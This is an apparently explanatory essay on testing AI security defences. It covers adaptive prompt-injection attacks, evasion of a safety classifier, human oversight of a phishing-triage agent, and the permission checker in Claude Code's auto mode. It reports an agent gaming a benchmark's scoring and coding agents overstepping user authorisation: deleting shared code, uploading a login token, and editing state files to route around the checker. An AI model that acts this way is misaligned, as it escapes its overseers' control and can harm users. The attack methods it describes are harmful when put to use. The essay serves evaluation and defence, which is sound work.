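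Agents can also improve the attack programs themselves. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether models could break published defences for image classifiers without help, and the best agent reached only 21% success on real defences. *Claudini* (2026) gave Claude Code more than 30 existing attack programs and let it write, test and revise new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that judges whether messages are safe. On 40 dangerous requests held back from development, the best existing program obtained a "safe" verdict 48% of the time, and Claude's best program did so 80% of the time. Against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, agents' programs raised the success rate from 82% to 100%. These programs need access to a model's internals, so they work directly only on models whose developers have published those internals.

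*Claudini* argues that every new defence should survive this kind of attack before anyone believes claims about its robustness. That seems a fair minimum, since the work is cheap and needs little supervision. But a tester still has to check the agent's work. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and started exploiting the scoring, for example by making its attacks longer than the rules allowed. The agents also did much worse without the library of earlier attacks, so a failed attack by a badly equipped agent is weak evidence that a defence works.

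*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most recent large test. Sixteen agents attacked each target together, sharing notes and able to see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make a model take an action unrelated to its user's request, such as recording health measurements when the user had asked it to book a tutor. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

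| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |

A tester with only the weaker attacker would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon was unbreakable. The stronger attacker broke it in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 by the end. Learning from one scenario to the next also made a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios when Argon's agents started without a list of known strategies, but in only 5% when they could add each success to the list and reuse it.

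The test may overstate the danger to a real product. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the safeguards outside the models. They also chose mostly harmless actions, to separate resistance to injected instructions from the ability to recognise danger. A model that follows an injected instruction to record a blood pressure reading might still not follow one to send out a password.

### Defences that have held up in 2026

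The most convincing success relied on ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups by a program that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Code that checked the model's answers before the user saw them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is practical when the company can specify which information must stay secret, such as passwords, but it is much less useful for judging whether an email is fraudulent.

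Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against rules on what the agent may do, also did well in a smaller test. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack they wrote to defeat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably not very good, since it did worse than the fixed ones. Narisetty and colleagues caution that the result is one small-scale data point from a weak model and a single type of attack.

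*CoER* (2026) reports even lower figures for a model that improves by training against an attacker. At most 0.17% of attacks succeeded across 1,187 cases, or about two attacks, but the developers used their own attacker. The same problem applies to GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, which found more successful attacks than human testers and reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, so a buyer of GPT-5.6 should ask for results against a different attacker.

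*RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an existing attack program, but in most configurations the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly claims only that the defence resists fixed attacks, since "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

Anthropic's models have also become much harder to attack. In Anthropic's browser test from July 2026, professional testers' attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios against Claude Opus 5 without added safeguards, and in none with checks on incoming text and outgoing actions. If the scenarios are typical, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the share in which such attackers would succeed with the checks in place. This limit does not apply to attackers with more skill or more than the testers' ten tries per scenario. Willison (2026) makes the same point about a public challenge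 in which 6,000 attempts failed, and still advises against using a model where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

### What a test report should state

A claim that a defence "stops 99% of attacks" means almost nothing without a description of the attacker. A credible report states who attacked, what they knew about the defence, what they could see, how many tries they had and how much time and money they spent. It also specifies the version tested, the setting and what counted as a success. Each of these can change the result a lot. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, letting a mid-strength attacker read the target's reasoning lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 73% to 61%. The setting had a larger effect on Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, 200 tries in a restricted coding environment all failed, but in a graphical interface the attacker had a 78.6% chance of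 success by the 200th try.

The report also has to make clear whether a percentage is a share of tries or of targets. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 without extra safeguards, only 0.56% of tries succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 200 tries in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic published both figures. For an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave the attacker 100 tries per environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. A reader can't tell from that figure alone whether attacks succeeded once in nearly every environment or many times in a few.

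The effort an attack takes deserves as much attention as the share of attacks stopped, because defences that stop similar shares can differ greatly in how long they delay an attacker. These are some of Nasr and colleagues' results for the search attack. The median covers only the scenarios in which the attack eventually worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack / search | Median tries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack / search | Median tries |
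|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 13 | 0% / 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 14 | 0% / 47% | 73.5 |
| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 21 | 0% / 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 46 | 0% / 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 20 | 0% / 71% | 110 |

With GPT-5 Mini, MELON hardly changes the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeds, but it nearly doubles the number of tries the attacker needs. That helps a company that blocks a sender after 20 suspicious messages, but it doesn't help if the attacker can practise elsewhere. PIGuard looks best with Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, so the report should also include false alarms.

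A good report for the company with the email filter might read like this (the figures are invented). Two outside testers attacked version 4.1 for ten working days and spent $4,000 on AI models. They had the filter's instructions and saw its score for each message, but had no access to the model's internals. They tried to get 50 different frauds past the filter. Two got through within 10 tries, 9 within 100 and 31 within 1,000.

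Each working message therefore took about $130 and two-thirds of a day's work to produce. That might deter someone who hopes to steal $200, but not a criminal who is planning a $500,000 fraud or who can reuse the message against a thousand other customers of the same product. The company could not have worked this out from the summary "stops 38% of frauds", although that would also be a correct description of the test result.

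### Guarantees against small changes

Attack tests can show only that particular attackers failed. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee against every attacker who makes only small numerical changes to the input. The system makes many copies of a numerical input, adds random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common verdict. A small change to the input barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a few of the verdicts.

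Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 exactly how far the guarantee extends. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the winning verdict has a probability of at least *p* on each noisy copy. No change smaller than

*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the verdict. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares across all the numbers.

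A detector might judge network connections by measurements such as duration and data volume, scaled so that one unit is a typical variation. If it classifies all 300 noisy copies of a connection as hostile with *σ* = 0.5, then by the rule of three, *p* is at least 99% with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the radius *R* is about 1.16. An attacker who alters four measurements equally would have to move each by at least 0.58 units to escape detection.

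Extra copies extend the radius slowly. If 3,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 1.55, and reaching 3 would take about three billion copies. More noise extends the radius faster but also hides differences the detector needs, so the detector makes more mistakes on ordinary traffic. The guarantee covers only the stability of the verdict, so if the detector wrongly calls a connection harmless, it is guaranteed to call nearby connections harmless too.

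The method is of little use against phishing, because an attacker who rewrites an email doesn't have to stay close to the original. The new version can describe the same fraud without sharing a sentence with the old one. Changing a single word can also turn a harmless message into a harmful one. New malware doesn't have to resemble any file the detector has already judged correctly, either. Researchers have extended smoothing to cover changes to a limited number of words or bytes, but an attacker can change all of them.

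### Whether strong test attackers are realistic

Anthropic points out that its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its system, and each failed try makes it more likely that someone will notice them. This objection is reasonable when a company has built its own defence, keeps the details private and watches for repeated failures.

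The protection that comes from noticing failed attacks is much weaker for a product that anyone can buy, because the attacker can practise on a private copy, where the victim sees none of the failures. The copy need not be the same version as the target. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models, and its attacks still succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 scenarios.

The objection was stronger when good attacks took experts a long time. Attackers can now leave much of the work to AI models, including open models that anyone can download. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke about 3% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, while Argon broke 13% when used to attack itself. A criminal with only open models is therefore at a real disadvantage against the best target. But the same two models broke about 90% of scenarios against the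 older Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that runs a cheap or outdated model to save money should assume that attackers have access to a model strong enough to break it.

As well as testing the filter on ordinary attacks, the company needs an adaptive test that allows as many tries as a real attacker would get. If outsiders can't obtain the filter and the company blocks senders after ten suspicious messages, the result that matters most in the invented report is 2 frauds out of 50. If anyone can buy the filter, the result that matters most is 31 out of 50.

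## Comparing the system with the people it would replace

A filter that misses 10% of attacks far exceeds a limit of 0.1%, but the analysts who do the job today may miss 20%. In an experiment with invented company emails, *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) found that unaided people mistook 25.3% of phishing emails for legitimate ones and 11.2% of legitimate emails for phishing. Professional analysts may do better, but a company has to measure its own analysts to find out.

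The comparison should cover the whole existing process, including reports that nobody opens. Suppose analysts have time to read half the reports and miss 20% of the attacks in those they read. Of 100 attacks, they misjudge 10 and never see 50, so the process misses 60%. An agent that reads everything and misses 30% would be a large improvement, unless the analysts are good at guessing which reports to open.

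The analysts and the agent also have to judge the same emails, because attacks may be easier to spot in one month than in another. The company can run the agent alongside the analysts without acting on its verdicts, then compare how many attacks only the analysts missed with how many only the agent missed. Suppose that out of 300 attacks, the analysts missed 40 that the agent caught, and the agent missed 20 that the analysts caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. A sample of this size can therefore show which of the two misses fewer attacks, even though it is far too small to prove a 0.1% miss rate. Someone other than these analysts has to decide which emails were attacks, because analysts graded against their own verdicts would never be counted as wrong.

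Even a fair comparison on ordinary mail makes the system look better than it should in one respect. It doesn't account for attackers practising on their own copy of the agent, which they can't do unnoticed on the company's analysts.

### A person's check has its own miss rate

People may be poor at checking an AI system's work, although companies often point to such checks when someone doubts the system. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

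The effect of human review also depends on which verdicts the person checks. A reviewer who sees only the emails marked malicious can remove false alarms but can't find attacks the system missed, and may dismiss some it caught. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who judge alerts with 90% accuracy. Moving from minimal review to reviewing every alert cuts the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but also lowers the share of attacks detected from 97.1% to 88.5%. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, but any imperfect reviewer of alarms will dismiss some real attacks.

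### Microsoft's trial

The most direct evidence on analysts working with an agent comes from Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. The trial assigned 167 professional analysts from outside the company at random to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about an agent.
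- The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue.
- The "Blind" group (59) had the same order as the Aware group but did not know that an agent had produced it.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors for the analysts to catch. To create a miss, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation suited to a harmless email of the same kind. Each queue contained one planted miss, one planted false alarm, and 23 emails that the agent had judged correctly, of which four were attacks and 19 were harmless.

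Bono told the Aware group that the agent was correct about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and 95% of the time when it called one harmless. Participants' pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

### Where the gains come from

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, with an F1 score up to 77% higher. He calculated both figures by assuming that the agent closed every email it called harmless, as the product does, and that the analysts read only the rest. In the experiment itself, the Aware group read all 25 emails.

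If the agent makes no errors, every email the analysts open is an attack, compared with about one in eight in an unsorted queue. Bono attributes 83% of the productivity gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. The gain falls to 3.1 times if the agent's precision and recall are both 80% and a fifth of the emails are attacks. When the Aware group read the whole queue, it finished only 11% sooner than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that uses the agent only for advice can therefore expect little of the advertised saving.

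The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.93, a 77% improvement after adjusting for the analysts' experience. Recall rose from 0.79 to 0.88 and precision from 0.42 to 1.00. The perfect precision was inevitable because analysts who receive no harmless emails can't raise a false alarm. The control group's low precision may partly reflect how the analysts were rewarded. Under Elkan's rule, someone who earns four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email should answer "malicious" whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 20%. The F1 score penalises the resulting false alarms as heavily as misses.

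The agent alone would have had 100% recall on these emails, so the analysts' review lowered recall to 88%. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a similar result for people who used a model to detect lies. The accurate model alone rated a random lie as more likely to be a lie than a random truth 90% of the time, but people guided by it did so only 76% of the time. A company should therefore test the system alone, the analysts alone, and the analysts using the system.

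An agent with 80% precision and recall is more realistic than a perfect one. Bono writes that these figures are close to what Microsoft measures internally on large random samples. The group using this agent had a recall of 0.70, against 0.79 for the control group. After adjustment for experience, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the productivity gains came with no loss of protection. This conclusion is too strong, because a trial with about 50 people in each group could easily miss a real loss. The 4-point gap also exceeds the 3 points either way that the trial's research question gave as an example of an acceptable difference.

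### When the agent was wrong

| What the analysts did | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised an attack that the agent also recognised | 88% | 82% |
| Recognised a harmless email that the agent also recognised | 86% | 65% |
| Called a harmless email malicious, as the agent wrongly had | 54% | 48% |
| Called an attack harmless, as the agent wrongly had | 46% | 17% |

The last row shows the trial's most important result on oversight. Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those attacks, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. Each analyst had one of these planted attacks, so about 26 of 56 people missed it with the verdict and 9 of 52 without. The gap is 29 percentage points, though with groups of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 46.

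The Aware group rejected some of the agent's verdicts, and the trial found no evidence that it was more likely than the control group to agree when the agent wrongly called an email malicious. It also spent 53% more time than the control group on each malicious email, and the agent's correct verdicts helped it recognise harmless messages. Both groups missed a little under a fifth of all attacks, but the Aware group's misses were much more concentrated among the attacks that the agent had missed, which are the ones a reviewer is there to catch.

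### Two readings of the result

Bono concludes that analysts should stop reviewing cases the agent has judged harmless. They will probably agree with the agent anyway, so the review takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

The same result also supports the opposite policy of keeping the review but hiding the agent's verdict from the analysts. Analysts who did not see the verdict caught 83% of the planted misses, which suggests the review was weak because analysts saw the verdict first.

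The trial's rates can be applied to the company with 1,000 reports a month and 100 attacks. Assume that the agent has 80% precision and recall, so that it flags 80 attacks and 20 harmless emails, and calls the other 900 harmless:

| Arrangement | Attacks missed, of 100 | Harmless emails called malicious, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts read everything without an agent | 18 | 318 |
| The agent closes "harmless" emails, and analysts read the rest | 30 | 11 |
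| Analysts read everything and see the verdicts | 19 | 134 |
| Analysts see the verdicts on flagged emails and judge the others blind | 13 | 319 |

Bono's recommendation has the most misses and by far the fewest false alarms. Even reviewers who see the verdicts catch 11 of the 20 attacks that the agent would have closed, so the benefit of review is more than minimal. Reviewers who don't see the verdicts catch about 17.

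Whether that is worth the time depends on how many attacks the agent misses. The control group took about 2.4 minutes per harmless email. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) Reading 900 closed emails would take 36 hours, or a little over two hours per attack found. Most companies would gladly spend that time to stop a serious fraud, though they would also have to deal with about 300 extra false alarms. If the agent missed only 1% of attacks, the analysts would spend more than 40 hours per attack found, and Bono's advice would be much easier to accept.

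There is also a point at which the agent closes emails unread without missing more than the analysts would alone. Analysts confirmed 88% of the attacks that the agent flagged and caught about 82% without it. If *m* is the agent's miss rate, the two processes are equally good when

0.88(1 − *m*) = 0.82

This gives *m* ≈ 7%. The difference between 88% and 82% could be due to chance. If the agent doesn't make analysts any better at judging the emails it flags, closing the others unread always lets through some attacks that analysts would have caught. The trial's 11 attacks are too few to establish whether the agent meets a 7% limit.

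### What the trial leaves open

The planted misses were attacks that the agent had recognised. An email that deceives the agent may also be harder for a person to recognise. If so, blind reviewers would miss more than 17%, and the last row of the table is too optimistic. All the attacks came from the same 11 malicious emails, so a few unusually obvious or convincing ones could have shifted the results.

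Email order may also explain part of the gap. In the Aware group, the planted miss came after the first five emails, among a long run of harmless messages, while in the control group it could come anywhere. People may become less careful during such a run whether or not they see a verdict. The Blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate on these emails would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report it.

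None of the emails in the trial came from an attacker trying to fool this agent. A prompt injection could make the agent write a persuasive explanation as well as a wrong verdict, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first would be reading the attacker's argument. The analysts were also new to the agent and used it for a single session, so the trial can't show how carefully they would check its verdicts after six months.

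Microsoft has an interest in concluding that customers should let its agent close emails, but it also published the 46% figure, which a vendor might have preferred to leave out. The agent may well have improved since the trial, which preceded its general release. A lower miss rate would strengthen the case for letting it close emails, but would not make analysts better at catching the misses that remain.

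### Automation bias in other work

Independent researchers have begun to study AI in working security teams, though they rarely know which verdicts were right. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for a university's security operations centre and examined 108 tickets on which six analysts chose to use it. In seven, the analyst closed an alert as benign after the assistant had classified it as malicious. By the study's counts, the analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. Most alerts there are harmless, so all 38 may have been correct. But nobody judged the tickets independently, and Banstola and colleagues say that analysts who had read the assistant's reasoning can't judge its accuracy.

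*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) found that people in a simulated security centre accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was confident. Those who saw errors early tended to stay sceptical, while a run of correct advice led others to accept nearly everything. The study gives no rates, but the pattern is worrying when an agent is good, because its first error may come after months of correct verdicts.

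*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those who received correct advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

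Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

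Not every study finds a large effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did a task from their job than when online workers judged something they had no stake in. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice on easy cases than the general public. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion from an AI as after one from a colleague. These results are a good reason not to assume that every analyst will follow the AI. But Bono's participants were professionals doing familiar work for performance pay, and the wrong verdicts still influenced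 many of them.

### What reduces it

One approach is to warn people about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial can't separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the traffic light, but Bono's Aware group also received general accuracy figures and still missed 46% of the planted attacks, so the traffic light may have mattered more. In security, the traffic light's value would depend on whether an email that deceives the agent also deceives the models rating it.

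Making corrections easy also helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when this took extra effort. Analysts will presumably also correct a system less often if they can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter version in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides the cases on which they disagree. They simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than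 giving people AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

Berger and colleagues' procedure has a serious weakness for security work. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because cases that misled the AI often misled people as well. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The procedure still did better on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but an attacker looks for cases in which it is wrong. In the email example, if a second analyst had to confirm each attack that a blind reviewer found, and did so only 47% of the time, the company would miss about 22 attacks a month, which is worse than letting reviewers see the verdicts. When reviewers disagree, the email should therefore stay open until someone has investigated it properly, instead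 of being decided by a quick vote.

Breast screening provides the largest body of evidence on blind review, because two people often read each mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the screening of 1.1 million women in England. At first screenings, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had found nothing, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not they could see the decision, and the number of cancers found did not clearly differ.

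This counts against the case for blind review of harmless verdicts, which correspond to "nothing found". But the study was not randomised, and clinics that hid the first decision may have differed in other ways. Knowing that a colleague found nothing also gives a second reader little information, because that is the result for about 95% of women, whereas the phishing agent gave a specific written reason for each verdict. A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a benefit from blinding. Screening detected 83% of cancers when second readers were blind and 76% when they were not, although clinics there did not use a third opinion to settle disagreements.

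Blind second readings also show how much the first reader misses. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms, and second readers found another 82. The first readers therefore missed at least 12% of the detectable cancers. Finding these extra cancers meant recalling 612 more women, most of whom did not have cancer.

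For the review to be blind, the analyst must not be able to guess the agent's verdict. An analyst given only emails that the agent has closed would know the verdict on all of them, so the company has to mix in flagged emails. Mixing also makes attacks less rare. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 30 students each handled 300 emails and detected attacks less well when only 1% of the emails were attacks. In the example above, about 2% of the closed emails are attacks, compared with 20% of each queue in Bono's trial, so analysts who reviewed only closed emails would probably miss more attacks than Bono's control group did.

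Airports have the same difficulty with baggage, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that many airports insert pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often and learn whether they caught them, and the airport can measure their performance on the job. A company could similarly plant known attacks among the emails its analysts review. If the analysts miss 10 of 50, their miss rate is roughly 20%, provided that the planted emails are as convincing as the attacks the agent misses. The best emails to plant are attacks that the agent is confirmed to have missed, which the company can collect by regularly sampling closed alerts.

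## A full assessment of automatic permission checks in coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. One wrong command can delete data or publish a password, so coding agents commonly ask the user before doing anything risky. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now gives most of these decisions to a permission checker, a model that decides whether an AI agent's proposed action may run. This arrangement, which Anthropic calls auto mode, is full delegation because approved commands run immediately. Anthropic and outside researchers have tested auto mode repeatedly since March 2026 and reported miss rates from under 6% to over 80%.

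### What auto mode replaced

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it changes a file or runs a command. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. If 97% of the proposed commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. It is more telling that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, because auto mode replaces no check for those users.

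The agent itself causes most of the errors at issue. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which Claude deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic calls such actions "overeager", meaning that the agent went further than the user had allowed while trying to finish the user's task.

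### How auto mode decides

An action passes through up to three steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because almost any damaging command could run under them.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. The user can inspect and undo them with version control, software that keeps a project's history.
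3. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project. The checker first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to err towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, the checker looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so the agent can't use them to persuade the checker to approve an action. It removes the results because they might include a prompt injection from a file or web page. A separate detector scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

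This protection also hides relevant information from the checker. If the agent looks up a list of running jobs and then cancels number 4417, the checker can't see whose job that is. Anthropic knowingly accepted this limitation. When it tried giving the checker the explanations and results, the checker did worse on overeager actions. With tool calls alone, the checker missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

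After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, return control to the user. Letting the agent continue reduces the disruption from false alarms, but it also gives an overeager agent several tries. If the checker missed 17% of dangerous actions and each try were independent, at least one of three tries would get through 43% of the time. In practice the tries would not be independent, and the agent has instructions to find a safer path instead of working around the block.

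### The launch figures

At launch, when the checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic published three measurements:

| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data thefts missed, of 1,000 invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both verdicts | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session with 300 harmless calls, the first verdict alone would block about 25, and the two verdicts together would block about one. But the second verdict also releases roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the first one stopped.

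The false-alarm rate is based on plenty of data, but all of it comes from Anthropic's employees, whose work may differ from customers' work. The miss rate is based on 52 actions, of which the checker missed about nine, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. These actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which the checker may also be more likely to miss.

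In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of changes, the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. It concluded that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

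### Vague requests

Ten days after that post, Ji, Li and colleagues published *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), which they describe as the first independent evaluation. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on computer systems, such as cleaning up old files. Each request made the goal clear but left open exactly which objects the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. While working on these requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something.

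Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised (95% interval 74% to 87%). Part of the cause was the second step of the design, which allows edits inside the project folder without sending them to the checker. These edits made up 36.8% of all actions. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often edited the file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. The miss rate on cleanup tasks was 92.9%.

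A company could have found this gap without testing, because the exemption for project files is a written rule. The exemption is safe only if nothing outside the project folder depends on a file inside it, which is not true when the project holds the settings of a live service.

The checker also performed badly on the 160 actions it did see. It blocked 29.7% of the actions it should have blocked and 31.9% of those it should have allowed, so it did no better than chance. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they chose a very different workload.

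### The evidence for making it the default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview on one plan for teams, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It published its evidence a week before 14 August, when auto mode became the default on most paid plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

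The main experiment compared the checker with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, and the checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

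| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed, the testers caught six. A person reviewing this way as a second check would therefore catch about 5% of what the checker misses. Testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the evidence on automation bias, although here people were approving an agent's requests rather than a checker's verdicts.

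The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and a developer working on a live database may read more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report the checker's false-alarm rate in this experiment or how many different commands it planted. If the 1,053 prompts drew on only 20 commands, the checker's 89% would be based on far fewer independent cases than it seems to be. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain. The experiment is good evidence that the checker beats a person clicking through dozens of prompts, at least when the command is obviously dangerous, but it didn't test people who review three important actions a day.

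Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weak because users chose their own mode and because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, then 100,000 sessions of each kind would include about six flagged sessions with such harm in manual mode and seven in auto mode, so auto mode's advantage would disappear.

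Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, then spent two weeks with Anthropic inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested the checker on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The stronger version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

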